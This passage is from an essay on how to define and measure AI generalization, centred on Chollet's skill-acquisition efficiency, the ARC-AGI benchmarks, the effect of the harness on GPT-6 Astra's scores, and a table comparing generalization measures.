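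difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

on each task, and its intelligence is an average over the tasks, with more weight for higher skill and for tasks that people value more. Take a task with a difficulty of 0.6 and two systems that both begin with 0.1 of the solution. If one reaches the required skill with 0.2 of experience and the other needs 0.8, their scores are 2 and 0.67, so the first is three times as efficient.

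A task can have low generalization difficulty and still be hard for a real network. For example, Zhao and colleagues' one-layer transformers could not count beyond their training length. But the shortest program that counts correctly up to that length probably just adds one until it reaches the end, which also works for longer sequences, so the task's generalization difficulty is close to zero.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, because no general procedure can find the shortest program that solves a task. Program lengths also depend on the choice of programming language, as they do for Mészáros and colleagues' ideal learner. Chollet mainly hopes that his definition will lead to better tests, and doesn't claim that it is the only correct one. He thinks intelligence can only be measured relative to some range of tasks, and chooses the range of human experience.

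### From grids to games

Chollet published the definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), whose later versions are called ARC-AGI (for artificial general intelligence). The tasks must be new to both the system and its developers, and should require only knowledge that humans have from birth. Following a theory from developmental psychology, Chollet lists four kinds of such knowledge: objects and their simple physics, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. The tasks may not use language or learned symbols such as arrows.

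An ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of colored grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by making objects fall or removing all but the largest shape. The solver has to work out the rule, which is different for each task, and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from the foundation that runs the tests, gives human results for the first two versions. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and together they solved all of them. Each ARC-AGI-2 task was solved by at least two members of the public without special training. To limit contamination, the foundation reports record scores only on unpublished tasks.

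The third version replaces the grids with small games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this as a change from passive reasoning to adapting on the fly. The player receives no instructions and has to act to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with humans. This brings the score closer to Chollet's definition, because actions measure experience within the game.

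The foundation tested about 500 members of the public to set the human baseline. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Humans can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the published games.

AI models did very badly at first. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions and 99.9% under others, the highest verified scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These scores do not cover the newest systems. *AI #197*, by thezvi, already names GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model.

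### Two harnesses

The two scores for Astra come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test and controls, among other things, what information the model can retain. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It retains the model's private reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

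ARC Prize ran Astra in both, at every setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. The costs are for a complete run on the unpublished games, rounded to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning setting | Score in Standard harness (%) | Score with Provider Adapter (%) | Cost in Standard harness | Cost with Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
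| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the no-reasoning setting, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the published games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only about a sixth as much text. OpenAI ran this test itself, but ARC Prize's results for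 Astra are consistent with its result. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to completing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

Many people compared the 99.9% figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement for one generation of models.

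The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model works under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with this harness. For a comparison with people, there is a good case for the Provider Adapter, because human players remember what they were thinking one move ago. A general-purpose memory also contains no information about the rules of any game, so in Chollet's terms it adds little prior knowledge of the task. The higher score, though, is for a model together with its memory system, and the definition of a capability used here already requires stating such conditions.

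### What a high score shows

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize describes how Astra worked out the mechanics of unfamiliar games and invented a compact notation for tracking objects, rules and plans. This is strong evidence that the model can learn a new game of this type from little experience with it. Memorization would be a poor explanation for the result, because the scored games are unpublished and every wasted action lowers the score.

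The evidence about Chollet's ratio is weaker. The number of actions measures experience during the test, but the definition also counts what the system had before it, which is a lifetime of experience for a human player and training that may include many games for a model. Developers can also practise for the format, since anyone can play 25 of the games online. If Goel is right that a description of a test is enough to optimize for it, unpublished games of the same type are only partly new to the developers, even though the system has never seen them.

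A model can score high on ARC-AGI-1 without any general ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with only 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data, that can do nothing except grid puzzles. Its designers built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into the model and created altered copies of the training examples. Training and answering took about four hours on one graphics processor, and the model solved about 76% of the published evaluation tasks with two attempts at each. A single model of this kind scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. These are the company's own figures on public tasks, so they are not comparable with verified scores.

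*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the whole approach ties intelligence so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that it risks measuring aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. The best reply is that ARC Prize keeps changing the puzzles. The small model's drop from 76% to 17% is what one would expect if a new version exposes specialized skill, and Astra's success at interactive games can't be due to a talent for static grids alone. But each new version is also a narrow class of tasks, which developers can study as soon as it is released. ARC Prize says that Astra's result is not proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

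A forecaster who saw Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 and expected similar gains on all other tests would have been wrong. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the general intelligence index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, the same score as the model it replaced. It improved on some tasks, such as long pieces of office work, and got worse at others, including scientific programming and questions about long documents. Artificial Analysis has since revised the index, and these were not tests of how fast a model learns.

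Efficiency also depends on what one counts, such as actions or money. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy on the ARC tests could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Astra's 99.9% run needed few actions but cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid people roughly $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses, so the same money would buy almost 1,500 human attempts.

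### Forecasting with these definitions

Chollet's definition seems the most promising for forecasts because it is about skills that a system does not have yet. If a system has quickly learned many unfamiliar games, it will probably learn the next one quickly too. But this forecast applies only to an existing system and to tasks similar to those in the test. We can't use it to predict how quickly a larger model that nobody has trained yet would learn such tasks.

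Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize expected that AI systems would still need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. Instead, once a frontier model had learned a game's mechanics, it generally played about as efficiently as a human. ARC Prize made this wrong prediction despite having a careful definition, a test built around it and scores for earlier models.

The table compares these definitions with the classical measures and the others discussed earlier. "Detects" means that the measure can show whether a model has an ability, but only once the model exists.

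| Definition | What it measures | What someone must know beforehand | Can it forecast an ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization gap | Average loss on fresh data minus average loss on training data | That fresh and training data have the same source | No |
| Excess risk | Average loss above the lowest achievable loss | The source, and the lowest achievable loss | Only at losses that similar models have already reached |
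| Risk under a changed distribution | Average loss in new conditions | How the conditions differ from training | Forecasts a score if only the frequencies of known inputs change; otherwise detects |
| Compositional and systematic generalization | Success on new combinations of familiar parts | The parts and the rules for combining them | Detects; could forecast untested combinations for a model known to be systematic |
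| Graded distance (Generalization Spectrum) | How success changes as test problems share less with a training problem | The training problem and a scale of distance | Detects |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | Skill gained, relative to prior knowledge, experience and difficulty | The range of tasks, and what the system and its developer already knew | Could forecast how fast an existing system learns similar tasks; ARC-AGI scores detect |
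| Exact learning | Correctness on every valid input | The true rule and the set of valid inputs | Detects errors; can confirm correctness if few rules are possible |
| Rule extrapolation | Whether a model keeps one rule after the prompt has broken another | Both rules, and which prompts never occur in training | Detects |
| Excess Description Length | Information from training examples that improves predictions on new ones | Examples with answers, and the loss after training | Detects, once training is over |
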